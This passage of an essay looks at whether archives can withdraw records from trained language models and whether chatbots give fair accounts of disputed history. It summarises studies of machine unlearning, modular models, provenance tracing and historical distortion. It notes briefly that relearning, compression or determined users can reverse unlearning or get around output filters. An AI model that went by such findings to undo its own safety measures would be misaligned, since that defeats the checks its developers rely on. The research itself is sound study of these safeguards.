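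Tamara Lanier's legal victory doesn't transfer easily to AI. Harvard owed her a duty because it had helped to create the photographs, whereas a company that copied Renty's picture from the web in 2023 had no part in making it. The ruling would be more relevant to a company that tricked or pressured people into making recordings for it. If someone asks an image generator for a photograph of an enslaved man in 1850, it might also produce a shirtless stranger in the style of Zealy's plates. Renty's descendants would struggle to claim that picture as his image because it doesn't show him, even though it may owe a good deal to him.

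A new government's claim to inherit records from an earlier one is strongest when the state needs them to do its job. Congo has a good claim to its geological maps, because the minerals are in Congo whoever drew the maps. The claim is weakest when the earlier government seized the records from people it persecuted, as with the Jewish archive in Iraq. Even a good claim is hard to apply to a model. Britain can give Kenya images of Kenyan files, but a company that trains a model on files from 37 colonies can't divide the weights among 37 governments. Kenya could ask for the training data that concerns it or for free use of the model. Both would be useful, but they wouldn't let Kenya control the model's answers about Mau Mau.

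These disputes also differ from disputes about AI training because they are over an original. Only one museum can have Renty's plate at a time, so someone has to choose between the claimants. AI training uses copies, which any number of people can have. That makes it harder to justify giving one claimant a veto over every use, and easier to share access, as the Library of Congress did. The holder may also lose very little by returning the original. The university could give the 1931 disc back to the singer's clan and still send the recording to the AI company, unless the clan had made the university agree not to.

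## Whether permission can be withdrawn after training

Suppose the university sends the recording and the clan objects two years later. The company can delete the file in minutes, but its model has already learned from it. Lo says training "cannot be undone", which is his main reason for treating it as a matter of stewardship. Engineers have several ways of trying to undo it, and some work better than others.

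### Why a record is hard to take out

Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the software gives the model a batch of text, works out how every weight should change for the model to predict that text slightly better, and makes the changes:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t, B_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the full list of weights at step $t$, $B_t$ is the batch, and $L$ measures how badly the model predicts that batch. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which $L$ rises fastest, so subtracting it improves the predictions, and $\eta$ keeps each change small. One transcript so changes a very large number of weights by tiny amounts. Even if the company had saved these changes, it couldn't just subtract them later, because every later step started from the changed weights. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2025), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, quotes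 a WIRED journalist who compared the task to trying to "recover the eggs from a finished cake".

Other documents may also repeat what the transcript contains, and a model can hold a single fact in several places. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that models use separate sets of weights for the same fact in different tasks. If an engineer removes what a model uses to answer questions about the cannery strike, the model may still be able to complete a sentence about it.

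If a company has published a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, anyone can keep copies, and nobody can recall those copies. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can at least replace it for everybody at once.

### Retraining without the record

The surest remedy is to delete the recording from the training data and train a new model from scratch, but this works only if the company finds every copy. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of the unwanted text stays in. They trained models with 800 million weights on general text and four specialised subjects, including virology and nuclear physics, and tried to keep subjects out by filtering the data. They scored each filtered model against an unfiltered one. A score of 1 means that filtering achieved nothing, and 0.5 means that the filtered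 model predicts the subject's texts as well as the unfiltered one did halfway through its training. When only half of the training data had labels, the filter missed many of the texts and the score was 0.85.

Those were whole subjects, and the result may differ for a single collection. Still, an archive shouldn't expect withdrawing its own files to have much effect while copies remain elsewhere.

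Retraining a leading model costs so much that no company is likely to do it for one song, but companies keep training new models anyway. If a company deletes the recording from its stored data now, it can leave the song out of its next model at almost no extra cost. Lo's warning about permanence therefore applies to a particular model but not necessarily to the company's later models. The old weights may survive, though. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A new model can also learn from text that an old one wrote.

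### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to have the same effect as retraining the model without the unwanted text, using a fraction of the computation. Engineers train the finished model a little more to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text, while also training it on text it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the minus sign in the training formula to a plus for the unwanted text.

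Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tried to make a Llama model forget the dates of twentieth-century events. It originally got 68.4% of them right, and a common unlearning method cut this to 33.0%. When they retrained the model on 80% of the events, its accuracy on the other 20% rose to 64.3%, even though they had chosen the two groups so that one revealed as little as possible about the other. The model had evidently kept most of the dates but stopped giving them. Unlearning also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 65.1 to 56.8.

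Their explanation is that unlearning changes the wrong things. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which vary much more in some directions than in others. The high-variation directions carry patterns that many texts share. Standard methods mostly alter these, and retraining on similar text soon restores them. For direction $k$, Xiao and colleagues estimate the share of the change that retraining reverses as

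$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variation in that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a positive constant. With a large $\sigma_k^2$, the share approaches 1 within a few steps. With a small one, it stays near 0 for a long time.

They therefore designed a method that works mainly in the low-variation directions. Combined with two earlier techniques, it cut accuracy on the dates to 25.9%, and retraining raised accuracy only to 30.9%. General knowledge hardly declined. This is an advance, and if many more like it follow, it may no longer be true that permission cannot be withdrawn after training. But the main tests covered only retraining, and forgotten text can return in other ways.

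Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper machines, and this can undo unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) explains that unlearning may change weights by less than a rounding step, in which case the compressed model is the same as if nothing had been unlearned. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method that kept word-for-word recall low even after compression. Retraining can also reverse unlearning. *BLADE* (2026) achieved almost complete forgetting on a standard test, but retraining the model on the forgotten material undid some of it.

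Text that is repeated often in training is harder to remove from a model. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which they repeated ten times as often as others. After unlearning, accuracy on questions about the biographies' subjects fell below 20% for both the rare and the repeated ones. But when given the beginning of a biography, the models completed the repeated ones about 20 points more accurately than the rare ones. In larger models, unlearning suppressed the answers more effectively but left more of the biographies intact. A clan that checked the company's work by asking the model questions could easily conclude that the song had been removed when it hadn't. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary tests and recommends adding hostile prompts and prompts in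 other languages.

A more thorough approach is to scramble the unlearned model's weights, then train it to imitate its earlier answers. It relearns what those answers contain, but not what was still hidden in the old weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that heavier scrambling made the resulting model more resistant to relearning the removed material, but took more compute.

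If engineers make a model's forgetting last, a bishop or a government could ask for it, just as a clan could. Xiao and colleagues warn that people could use durable unlearning to suppress useful knowledge or to hide where a model's knowledge came from.

### Filtering the answers

An output filter blocks answers that contain the song without changing the weights. The company could install one the day the clan complains, and it might prevent most of the harm if the model runs on the company's own servers. But Roland and colleagues point out that filters leave the model's underlying ability intact, so determined users can often get around them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. The filter also has to recognise the song, so the company might have to keep some version of the words that the clan asked it to delete.

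### Tracing an answer to its source

A company can remove material more easily if it knows where the model learned it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with the full training data of Ai2's open OLMo models, which for one model is 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool selects the longest and most unusual matches and shows documents that contain them, in about 4.5 seconds on average.

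If a model recited a verse of the mourning song, such a tool could find copies that the clan had never heard of. However, Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, and that nobody should treat it as a citation. The tool also handles rewording badly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code and found that it did poorly on longer passages in which someone had renamed the variables. A paraphrase of the cannery worker's interview would probably cause the same problem. Finally, the tool needs the complete training data, which most companies keep secret.

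Other methods estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, which roughly means how different the answer would have been without that document. *TRAK* (2023) tested one such method by using it to look for the abstracts from which a model had learned a new fact. In principle, these methods could catch a paraphrase. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions, the classical version, unworkable for trillions of tokens.

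### Models with removable parts

FlexOlmo, which Ai2 released in July 2025, trains a separate part of the model on each owner's data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) began with a model of 7 billion weights trained on public text. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes it, and trains a new module beside it on their data, which never has to leave their computers. Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the modules work together when combined. A router then chooses which modules to use for each fragment of text. To withdraw an owner's data, whoever runs the model deletes that owner's module and its entry in the router.

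Shi and colleagues played the part of the owners, with seven collections that included news, academic papers and Reddit posts. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. They show that result only in a chart, but they give figures for the model with all its modules and for the public model alone:

| Score out of 100 | All modules | Public model alone |
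|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 52.4 | 42.4 |
| News writing | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Mathematics | 48.5 | 8.2 |

The public model wrote news fairly well even though Shi and colleagues had removed news articles from its training text. Deleting a module removes the owner's data, but the rest of the model may have learned similar things from other data. The news score also measures writing quality, as judged by another model, not whether FlexOlmo retains particular articles.

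Another of their tests is more relevant to an archive. They gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many it continued almost word for word. With the mathematics module, the model did so for 0.7% of them. The public model, which had not been trained on the documents, did so for 0.1%, apparently because some openings allow only one likely continuation.

This clean separation is harder to keep in post-training. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that freezing the shared layers at that stage made the modules much worse, so they let each module's training change those layers and then averaged the results. If an owner withdrew from such a model, deleting their module would still leave their small contribution in the averaged shared layers.

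Adding removable parts to a finished model is harder still. Many models consist of modules called experts, but *EMO* (2026) found that ordinary models of this kind break down when engineers use only a few of the experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moved hazardous biology knowledge into removable experts after training. Removing those experts lowered one model's accuracy on the subject by about 15 points, to 64.3%, before further clean-up. The model still had much of the knowledge at that stage.

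Roland and colleagues built the modules into models of up to 5 billion weights from the start. Removing a module worked nearly as well as retraining without the data, and one training run replaced five. When half of the data had no labels, their method scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85, perhaps because unlabelled text on a subject tends to end up in the module that already handles that subject. This tendency would help with copies nobody has found. They don't know whether the method would work in the largest models or after post-training.

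### Withdrawing 500 recordings

In another invented example, a community lets a company train on transcripts of 500 recordings, then withdraws its permission. By that time historians have published 40 quotations from the recordings, and two websites have scraped the whole set. The company's training data contains the original transcripts, the quotations and the scraped copies.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
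|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the community's files | The files the community supplied | Both scraped copies and the quotations, from which the new model can learn nearly everything again |
| Retraining after a search for copies | The supplied files and the scraped copies | The quotations |
| Unlearning | Most direct answers | Probably much of the content, which may return after further training |
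| Output filter | Passages that the filter recognises | Everything in the weights |
| Tracing | Nothing | Everything, but the company can now find exact copies |
| Deleting the community's module | What the module learned from the supplied files | What the public part learned from the scraped copies and quotations |
| Deleting from a retrieval index | The transcripts and the links to them | Whatever the weights hold |

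The scraped copies matter more here than the choice of method. Exact matching should find them easily, and once they are removed, only the quotations remain in the data used for retraining. The community has a weaker claim to the quotations, because they are in books that anyone can read and a historian's argument may depend on them.

Retrieval is much easier to reverse, as Lo argues. If the company had only looked up the transcripts when someone asked a question, it could delete them from its index and stop quoting them the same day. The community could check this by asking for a passage. But the model's weights may still contain some of the content from the scraped copies and the quotations. The model could repeat the same story without a link, so users would lose the provenance and the community would gain little privacy. A system that searches the live web might also find one of the scraped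 copies. The community should therefore ask the company both to delete the files and to stop the model from using what it learned in training to answer questions about the recordings.

### What law and contracts offer

An opt-out signal is an instruction to crawlers, usually in a website's robots.txt file, not to take the site's content for AI training. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the copyright holder has reserved that right. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed a 2025 EU code of practice that commits them to following robots.txt, but Meta refused to sign it.

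These signals don't affect models that companies have already trained. Each signal also applies to a website rather than a recording, so it wouldn't protect the copies on the two scrapers' sites. Labels have a similar limit, because a crawler takes the file without them. The right to opt out belongs to the copyright holder, probably the anthropologist's heirs for the mourning song.

Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies to publish a summary of the content used to train each new general-purpose model. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining companies a year later, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. The Commission's template covers the main datasets and the largest 10% of the web domains that a company scraped, but not individual works. The community might learn that the company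 had scraped one of the two sites, but not whether it had taken the community's recordings.

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Nobody has yet ordered a company to delete a leading language model. When Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books in 2025, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

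Courts also disagree about whether weights contain copies. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, a London court ruled that an image generator was not a copy of the photographs used to train it. The Munich view would give copyright holders a better basis for demanding removal, at least of text that a model can reproduce.

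Contracts can do more. Lo argues that training ends an archive's control "unless contractual protections are established in advance". He wants companies to log which materials enter their training data, as they already can. With such a log, a contract could require the company to leave withdrawn files out of every later model. It could also require the company to keep the files in a removable module. None of this would bind the two scrapers. Lo also warns that when an archive puts its scans in a shared repository, the repository's terms may decide what companies can do with them.

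### How far the custodians' claim holds

Lo is right about published weights, because nobody can make everyone who downloaded them delete their copies. But his claim is too strong for models on a company's own servers, since the company can retire the model and train the next one without the files. It can't yet cheaply remove one collection from an existing general-purpose model and prove to the archive that the collection is gone. The archive would have to trust the company, so it has good reason to settle the terms before sending anything.

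The claim is also weakest on technical grounds for the unpublished letters and recordings that Lo most wants to protect. If the archive's file is the only copy, the next model can't learn the same content from quotations or scraped copies, and unlearning works better on material that appeared rarely in training. A transcript that has been on the web for years is much harder to withdraw. Archives have good reason to refuse training on unpublished material while companies offer no way to withdraw it. That reason no longer applies if a company keeps the material in a module it can delete, doesn't publish the weights, and lets an outsider check the deletion.

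## Whether a model can give a neutral account of a disputed past

An archive that has agreed good terms with an AI company still has to worry about the answers a model will give using its records. Suppose the terms allow the company to use the cannery interview. The plant's owners want the model to describe an ordinary business caught up in a labour dispute, the picketer's granddaughter wants it to describe a beating, and both would probably call their version neutral.

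People use "neutral" in at least three ways. A neutral account may be one in which every statement is true, one that chooses fairly among true statements, since no answer has room for all of them, or one that leaves readers' opinions unchanged. An account can be neutral in one sense but not another. "Employees recalled tensions with management" is accurate but badly selected. An answer that included the beating would be accurate and better selected, but it would probably make readers more sympathetic to the strikers.

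### Whether the statements are true

Researchers have tested chatbots' accuracy mostly on atrocities. In 2024 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, warned that ChatGPT had described mass drownings of Jews that never happened, and that Google's Bard had made up quotations from witnesses. Makhortykh calls such errors "routine Holocaust distortion" because ordinary questions produce them.

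The most detailed audit, *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026), also tested early chatbots. It put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and compared the 666 answers with a baseline drawn from Western and Ukrainian experts. Even the best combination of chatbot and language matched the baseline only about half the time, while Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian matched it around 30% of the time or less. More than half of Bard's answers contained invented material, including testimony from witnesses who never existed.

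The audit came out in April 2026, but the answers date from September 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The chatbots did best on general questions about the Holocaust, where Bard and ChatGPT got about 70% right in English, and worse on lesser-known massacres. When asked in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians, ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers. The weakness on lesser-known events is more likely to have lasted than the exact percentages, because models still recall little-covered subjects worst.

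Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, asked five models about claims that deniers make. The models were generally accurate on the Holocaust but inconsistent on the Cambodian genocide, where they sometimes accepted a denier's framing. Part of the reason may be that Khmer, Cambodia's main language, accounts for about 0.12% of web content, compared with 20% for English.

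### What models leave out

A model can also mislead people without stating anything false. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote one account based on mainstream scholarship and one based on a distortion that a government or movement had promoted. They then asked five medium-sized models for 11 kinds of text about each event, including textbook passages, museum labels and social media posts. They used three models to judge which account each text was closer to.

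When the request was neutral, between 10.6% and 31.6% of texts, depending on the model, were no closer to the scholarly account than to the distorted one. Most of these texts softened or dropped the worst facts, or treated the two accounts as equally valid. Very few presented the distortion as true. As an example of softening, Ortu and colleagues describe a state-caused famine being called "agricultural difficulties". A reader who doesn't already know about the famine has no reason to doubt the phrase.

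The models did worst on social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and best on fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages. Since the events were the same, the models seem often to have had the facts and left them out when the format was short or ceremonial. (A museum that uses AI to draft its labels should probably ask for a fact check first.)

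The failure rates are rough. No historians took part, and the human check covered only 30 texts, where the judges agreed with the majority of five people 86.2% of the time. Texts that give both sides without deciding between them also score worse on the scale, even though some of the debate prompts asked for this.

Similarly, *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), from Todd Presner's lab at UCLA, reports that models often get well-documented events right, but leave out important details, avoid politically charged words and add a consoling moral about resilience or hope. In the Ukrainian audit, Bard added moral remarks to more than 80% of its English answers about particular massacres of Poles, but about a quarter as often in Russian. It is hard to justify calling a massacre horrific mainly for readers of one language, even though the description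 itself is not biased.

### Who invented the radio

Disputes over inventions are a good test of selection because the main facts are usually well documented and the disputes anger few people. Russia honours Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio and celebrates Radio Day each year, while Italy credits Guglielmo Marconi. In June 2026, *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues) asked 11 models about 21 inventions and discoveries with rival claimants. Five models came from China, five from the United States and one from Europe.

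Some questions named nobody ("Who invented the radio?"), and others named two rival claimants, in both orders. Guey and colleagues asked each model every question five times in each of 12 languages and got 75,896 usable answers. Two of the models then recorded which claimants each answer named, and the main analysis did not use any model's coding of its own answers.

The models usually acknowledged the dispute. They presented the credit as open in 60.5% of answers, favoured one claimant but mentioned a rival or some doubt in 34.9%, and gave a single claimant as settled fact in 4.6%. They gave a single claimant as settled in 11.2% of answers when the question named nobody, but in 3.1% when it named two people. So users who have never heard of a rival, and most need to, are the least likely to be told about one. For insulin, 23.6% of answers gave one name as settled, although the Romanian scientist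 Nicolae Paulescu has a documented claim against Canada's Frederick Banting.

The language of the question also affected which names came up:

| Claimant | Language of the claimant's country | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
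| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |
| Nicolae Paulescu (insulin) | Romanian | 68% | 69% |

The models named famous English-speaking claimants in every language, so these claimants had almost nothing to gain. Most of the large gains went to less famous claimants from elsewhere, though the models named Paulescu no more often in Romanian.

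To estimate the effect across all the claimants, Guey and colleagues adjusted for the length of the answer, the form of the question, and each claimant's prominence and official commemoration. They got an odds ratio of 1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.33 to 2.43. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

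An odds ratio of 1.80 would raise a 50% chance of being named to about 64%, and a 90% chance to only about 94%. So the ratio doesn't mean that models name people 80% more often in their own language. The average rise was 6.3 percentage points, which makes Popov's 37 points very unusual.

The most likely cause is that people write more about Popov in Russian. The effect was stronger for claimants whose countries commemorate them with honours such as stamps, statues and holidays. But Choe Yun-ui gained in Korean without any such honours, and the length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language explained very little. State media can also slant a model's answers in one language, but this pattern could have arisen without anyone planning it.

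As a control, Guey and colleagues included magnetic resonance imaging, whose three main claimants are all associated with English. They therefore expected no language effect, and they report "little or no" effect. Their full results show that the models named each claimant 2 to 4 points more often in English. That difference is far too small to explain the gain for Popov, but it suggests that some of the smaller gains are unrelated to rivalry between nations.

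The study has other limits. No person checked the coding, though the two coding models agreed on 98.4% of decisions about who was named. Nine of the 12 languages are European, and Bi Sheng is the only Chinese claimant. The models nearly always replied in the language of the question, so the effect could come from reading that language or from writing in it.

The study also counts which men an answer mentions without measuring who gets the credit. The models named Marconi almost every time in any language, so a Russian answer that names Popov may still favour Marconi. On this measure the Russian answers were fairer than the others, because they usually mentioned both men. A developer could improve the English answers by having them mention Popov too, without deciding who invented the radio.

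### How the question steers the answer

More contentious subjects gave similar results. In *Whose story wins?*, Pelevina and Mervaala (2026) questioned ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral in Finnish, Swedish and English about climate policy, colonialism and NATO in the Nordic countries. When asked how NATO's growing presence undermined the security of Indigenous peoples, the models described military construction on Indigenous land and the neglect of local voices. When asked how it improved that security, ChatGPT and Mistral described better infrastructure and healthcare. DeepSeek stayed critical of NATO and sometimes repeated China's official position.

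The models also named oil and forestry companies when Pelevina and Mervaala asked who had obstructed climate policy. When asked about the "responsibility" of the Finnish forest industry, the models mostly repeated the industry's own account of steady progress. Pelevina and Mervaala consider the question's wording ostensibly neutral, but companies also use the Finnish word, *vastuullisuus*, for their own good conduct, so the question may have prompted that account.

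The study's finding about the Sámi is more troubling. Indigenous perspectives were largely missing from answers about NATO or the oil industry unless the question mentioned Indigenous peoples. Even answers about colonialism, which described the seizure of Sámi land and forced assimilation, included little from the point of view of the colonised. The study was qualitative and had no fixed baseline, so it can't show how often this happens. But it fits the finding about inventors, who were much more likely to appear in an answer when the question named them. Someone who asks about Norwegian oil without having heard of the Sámi may not learn of them from the answer.

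### Whether readers change their minds

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether a model's choices affect readers. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were also factually accurate.

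Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 for people who had read Wikipedia and 3.57 for those who had read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries. The researchers also had GPT-4o write summaries with a liberal or conservative slant, and their readers averaged 3.67 and 3.36 respectively. The liberal summaries shifted the opinions of readers of every ideology, but the conservative ones had a clear effect only on conservatives.

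The gap between Wikipedia and the ordinary summaries is small, at 0.14 standard deviations. A gap of that size would make the average GPT-4o reader's opinions more liberal than those of about 56% of the Wikipedia readers. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant difference in any group. A shift of this size could still matter if millions of people read similar summaries, but participants gave their opinions right after reading, and the effect may fade.

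GPT-4o is also an old model now, and newer ones may lean differently or not at all. Shu and colleagues told GPT-4o to write as a "historian and teacher", which might have affected its tone. They report that the liberal framing persisted under a simpler instruction and also appeared in summaries of similar events, including anti-union protests. However, they ran those checks only on the texts, not on another group of readers.

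Wikipedia isn't obviously a neutral baseline either. Under its policy, editors should present published views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, but an article that follows this rule can still change readers' opinions. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so Wikipedia may itself have moved people in one direction or the other. The results show that two accurate texts can have different effects, but not which of them is slanted.

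Training a model to have no effect on opinions would be a mistake. Someone who learns that a foreman beat a picketer has a good reason to think worse of the management. To prevent that change, the model would have to leave out the beating or find something equally bad about the strikers. Changes in opinion are more useful as a warning that somebody should compare the content and wording of two summaries when both are accurate but affect readers' opinions of the same event differently. Scores for even-handedness between American political parties could easily fail to show such a difference.

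### Telling a dispute from a denial

Fair selection is the most useful of the three ideas, but requiring a model to present every side would give Holocaust deniers a place beside historians. A model can reasonably say "this is disputed" about the radio, but that would be a terrible answer to whether the Nazis gassed people at Auschwitz.

Historians of the Holocaust have argued for decades over whether Hitler intended genocide from early on or whether it grew out of decisions by many officials during the war. Both sides accept that Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, and both are trying to explain the same documents. Deniers have to dismiss the documents as forgeries and the survivors as liars. The debate over causes gives them no support, and a model shouldn't present denial as another school of thought.

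To tell the two apart, a model should identify exactly what people disagree about. If they disagree about causes, motives or significance, it should describe the main positions and the evidence for each. For example, Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025), in *ROBOPSY PL[AI]*, had several models narrate a game about the 1936 murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick in Vienna. ChatGPT stressed the influence of right-wing ideology on the killer, a former student. When the researchers asked Grok to check the transcript, its reply described the killer's motives as personal and psychological. A good answer would mention both explanations.

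When people disagree about whether something happened, the model should check whether each claim can account for the evidence against it. The expert witnesses in David Irving's libel case did this with his books. A model with access to the sources could do a rougher version of this.

Estimates of the death toll in the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine, run from 3.9 to 7 million, so an honest answer from a model gives a range. But the figure for Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv where the Germans killed about 33,000 Jews in September 1941, is well established. When ChatGPT answered 30,000 to 60,000 in the 2023 audit, it suggested a doubt that historians don't have.

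A true statement can be useful to deniers. The tribunal that tried Khmer Rouge leaders found that they had committed genocide against Cambodia's Vietnamese and Cham minorities, but it did not count the deaths of ethnic Khmers, who made up most of the dead, as genocide. If a model reports this accurately but leaves out that the regime's rule killed 1.7 to 2 million people, an apologist could quote its account word for word.

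A model can't settle whether a claim is denial just by counting experts or official sources. While Britain was hiding its colonial files, a model that relied on official sources might have treated the Kenyans who described torture as a fringe. But their claims fitted the evidence better as more of it came out, whereas Holocaust deniers have to explain away an enormous record that is already public. A model should treat a claim more generously when the people accused control the missing evidence.

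Users may also ask for a distorted account. When Ortu and colleagues explicitly requested one, the share of non-factual texts ranged from 80.7% to 96.9% across models. Complying is sometimes defensible, because a teacher may want a sample of Soviet propaganda and will know what it is. But one of their examples asks for a social media post defending a country against "false accusations", and people who read that post wouldn't see the prompt that produced it. A model can explain what deniers claim and where they are wrong without writing the post.

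A model can give a neutral account more easily when someone has published a direct answer to the denier's question. Around 2000, people who typed "Did the Holocaust really happen?" into a search engine tended to get deniers' websites, because reputable institutions hadn't thought to address the question. According to Lee and colleagues, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum responded by expanding its online resources and working with Google to make them easier to find. AI systems that search the web have the same weakness with less famous atrocities. Historians who know those events could help by publishing plain rebuttals, preferably in the languages of the places where the atrocities happened.

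## When a true record should be withheld

A fair answer about the cannery strike could mention that the worker's brother crossed the picket line. This is true and relevant, but she closed that part of her interview until 2045, and he may still be alive. Everyone who claims authority over the record accepts some withholding of this kind. Even advocates of open access would remove the names of abuse victims who request it. The groups disagree about which reasons justify withholding and who gets to check them.

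### How archives close records

The simplest tool is a closure period. The United States opens its census returns after 72 years and Britain after 100, when most of the adults in them have died. Nobody has to judge individual returns, so the rule takes little work to apply and is hard to manipulate in anyone's favour, but it also withholds many harmless pages.

Sensitivity review is slower and more precise. Before a file opens to the public, a reviewer checks it for sensitive material, such as medical details, informants' names and untested accusations, and can withhold the whole file, a page or a single name. A British government department that wants to keep a historical record closed normally has to cite an exemption in the freedom of information law and justify the closure to an advisory council with outside members. The catalogue then usually shows that the record exists and when it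 should open.

Reviewers could just about manage this with paper records, but a department's emails can run to millions, so archivists increasingly use software to pick out the risky ones. The software easily finds a social security number but may miss a sentence that identifies someone only to their neighbours.

Donors can add their own conditions, although courts can override them. Between 2001 and 2006, Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and led them to believe that nobody would hear the tapes while they were alive. In 2011 the US government, at Britain's request, subpoenaed tapes that might concern the 1972 murder of Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten. The courts made the college hand over some of them.

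People can also ask an archive to take down a record already online. A careful archive keeps the original and removes the online copy while it considers the request. It then puts the copy back, edits it, or closes the record until a set date.

### Who may read a Stasi file

Germany's Stasi Records Act is the best legal model for deciding who may read what, because it gives people different rights to the same page. FIM-Portal (2023), a German government site, explains that the law distinguishes between the people the Stasi targeted, third parties, people who benefited from the Stasi, and its employees. Informers count as employees. In outline, the rules are:

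| Reader | What they may see |
|---|---|
| Someone the Stasi targeted | Their own file and, on request, the real names of the informers who reported on them |
| A third party named in someone else's file | The passages about them, if they can help archivists find these |
| A former employee or informer | Their own personnel file, but the reports they wrote only if they show a legal interest that outweighs the victims' privacy |
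| A close relative of someone dead or missing | Records needed for certain purposes, such as finding out what happened to the person |
| A researcher or journalist | Records on the Stasi's work, including employees and public figures in their public roles, usually without private people's names |

The law applies these categories to each piece of information separately. Suppose the Stasi bugged a teacher's flat in 1975 and recruited her in 1980 to report on her colleagues. She is a victim in the records of the bugging and an informer in the records of her reports, so being a victim in 1975 doesn't entitle her to keep her later informing secret.

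Under the *Stasi Files Act (Stasi-Unterlagengesetz, StUG)*, in an older translation, people may use what they learn from their files, but the archive must not harm other people's legitimate interests by releasing the files. Archivists therefore black out names, birth dates and addresses. The Bundesarchiv's *Why are Stasi files redacted?* illustrates this with the confiscated passport of the singer Wolf Biermann. It shows one excerpt redacted and another published with consent.

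Relatives can't use Stasi files for property disputes, family conflicts or a search for biological parents, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Access for Private Individuals*. This seems harsh on someone looking for a father, but the Stasi got much of the information by spying, and the law opens the files to help people come to terms with the dictatorship, not for general use.

More than 2 million people have gained access to their files since 1992, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Access to Stasi Records*, so the system can work on a large scale. A chatbot would struggle to copy it because the system depends on the archive checking who is asking, and a chatbot usually can't tell the teacher from one of the colleagues she informed on.

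### Removing a search result

In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Years later, people who searched Google for his name still found them. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that he could have such links removed from searches for his name if the information was no longer relevant and the public had no overriding interest in it. People call this the right to be forgotten. The newspaper could keep the pages online, where anyone could still read them.

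The right to erasure in EU data protection law does not apply where erasure would prevent or seriously impair archiving in the public interest. A public archive can therefore usually keep an accurate file that its subject wants destroyed, though it may have to limit who sees it.

Removing a search result leaves the evidence where it was. A historian can still find the notices by searching for the auction, and Google could restore the link if Costeja González ran for finance minister. But nobody can restore a record once its only copy is destroyed. Some remedies fall between these two, such as the one in *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), where the European Court of Human Rights upheld an order to remove a driver's name from a newspaper's online report of a fatal crash in 1994 although the printed paper still named him.

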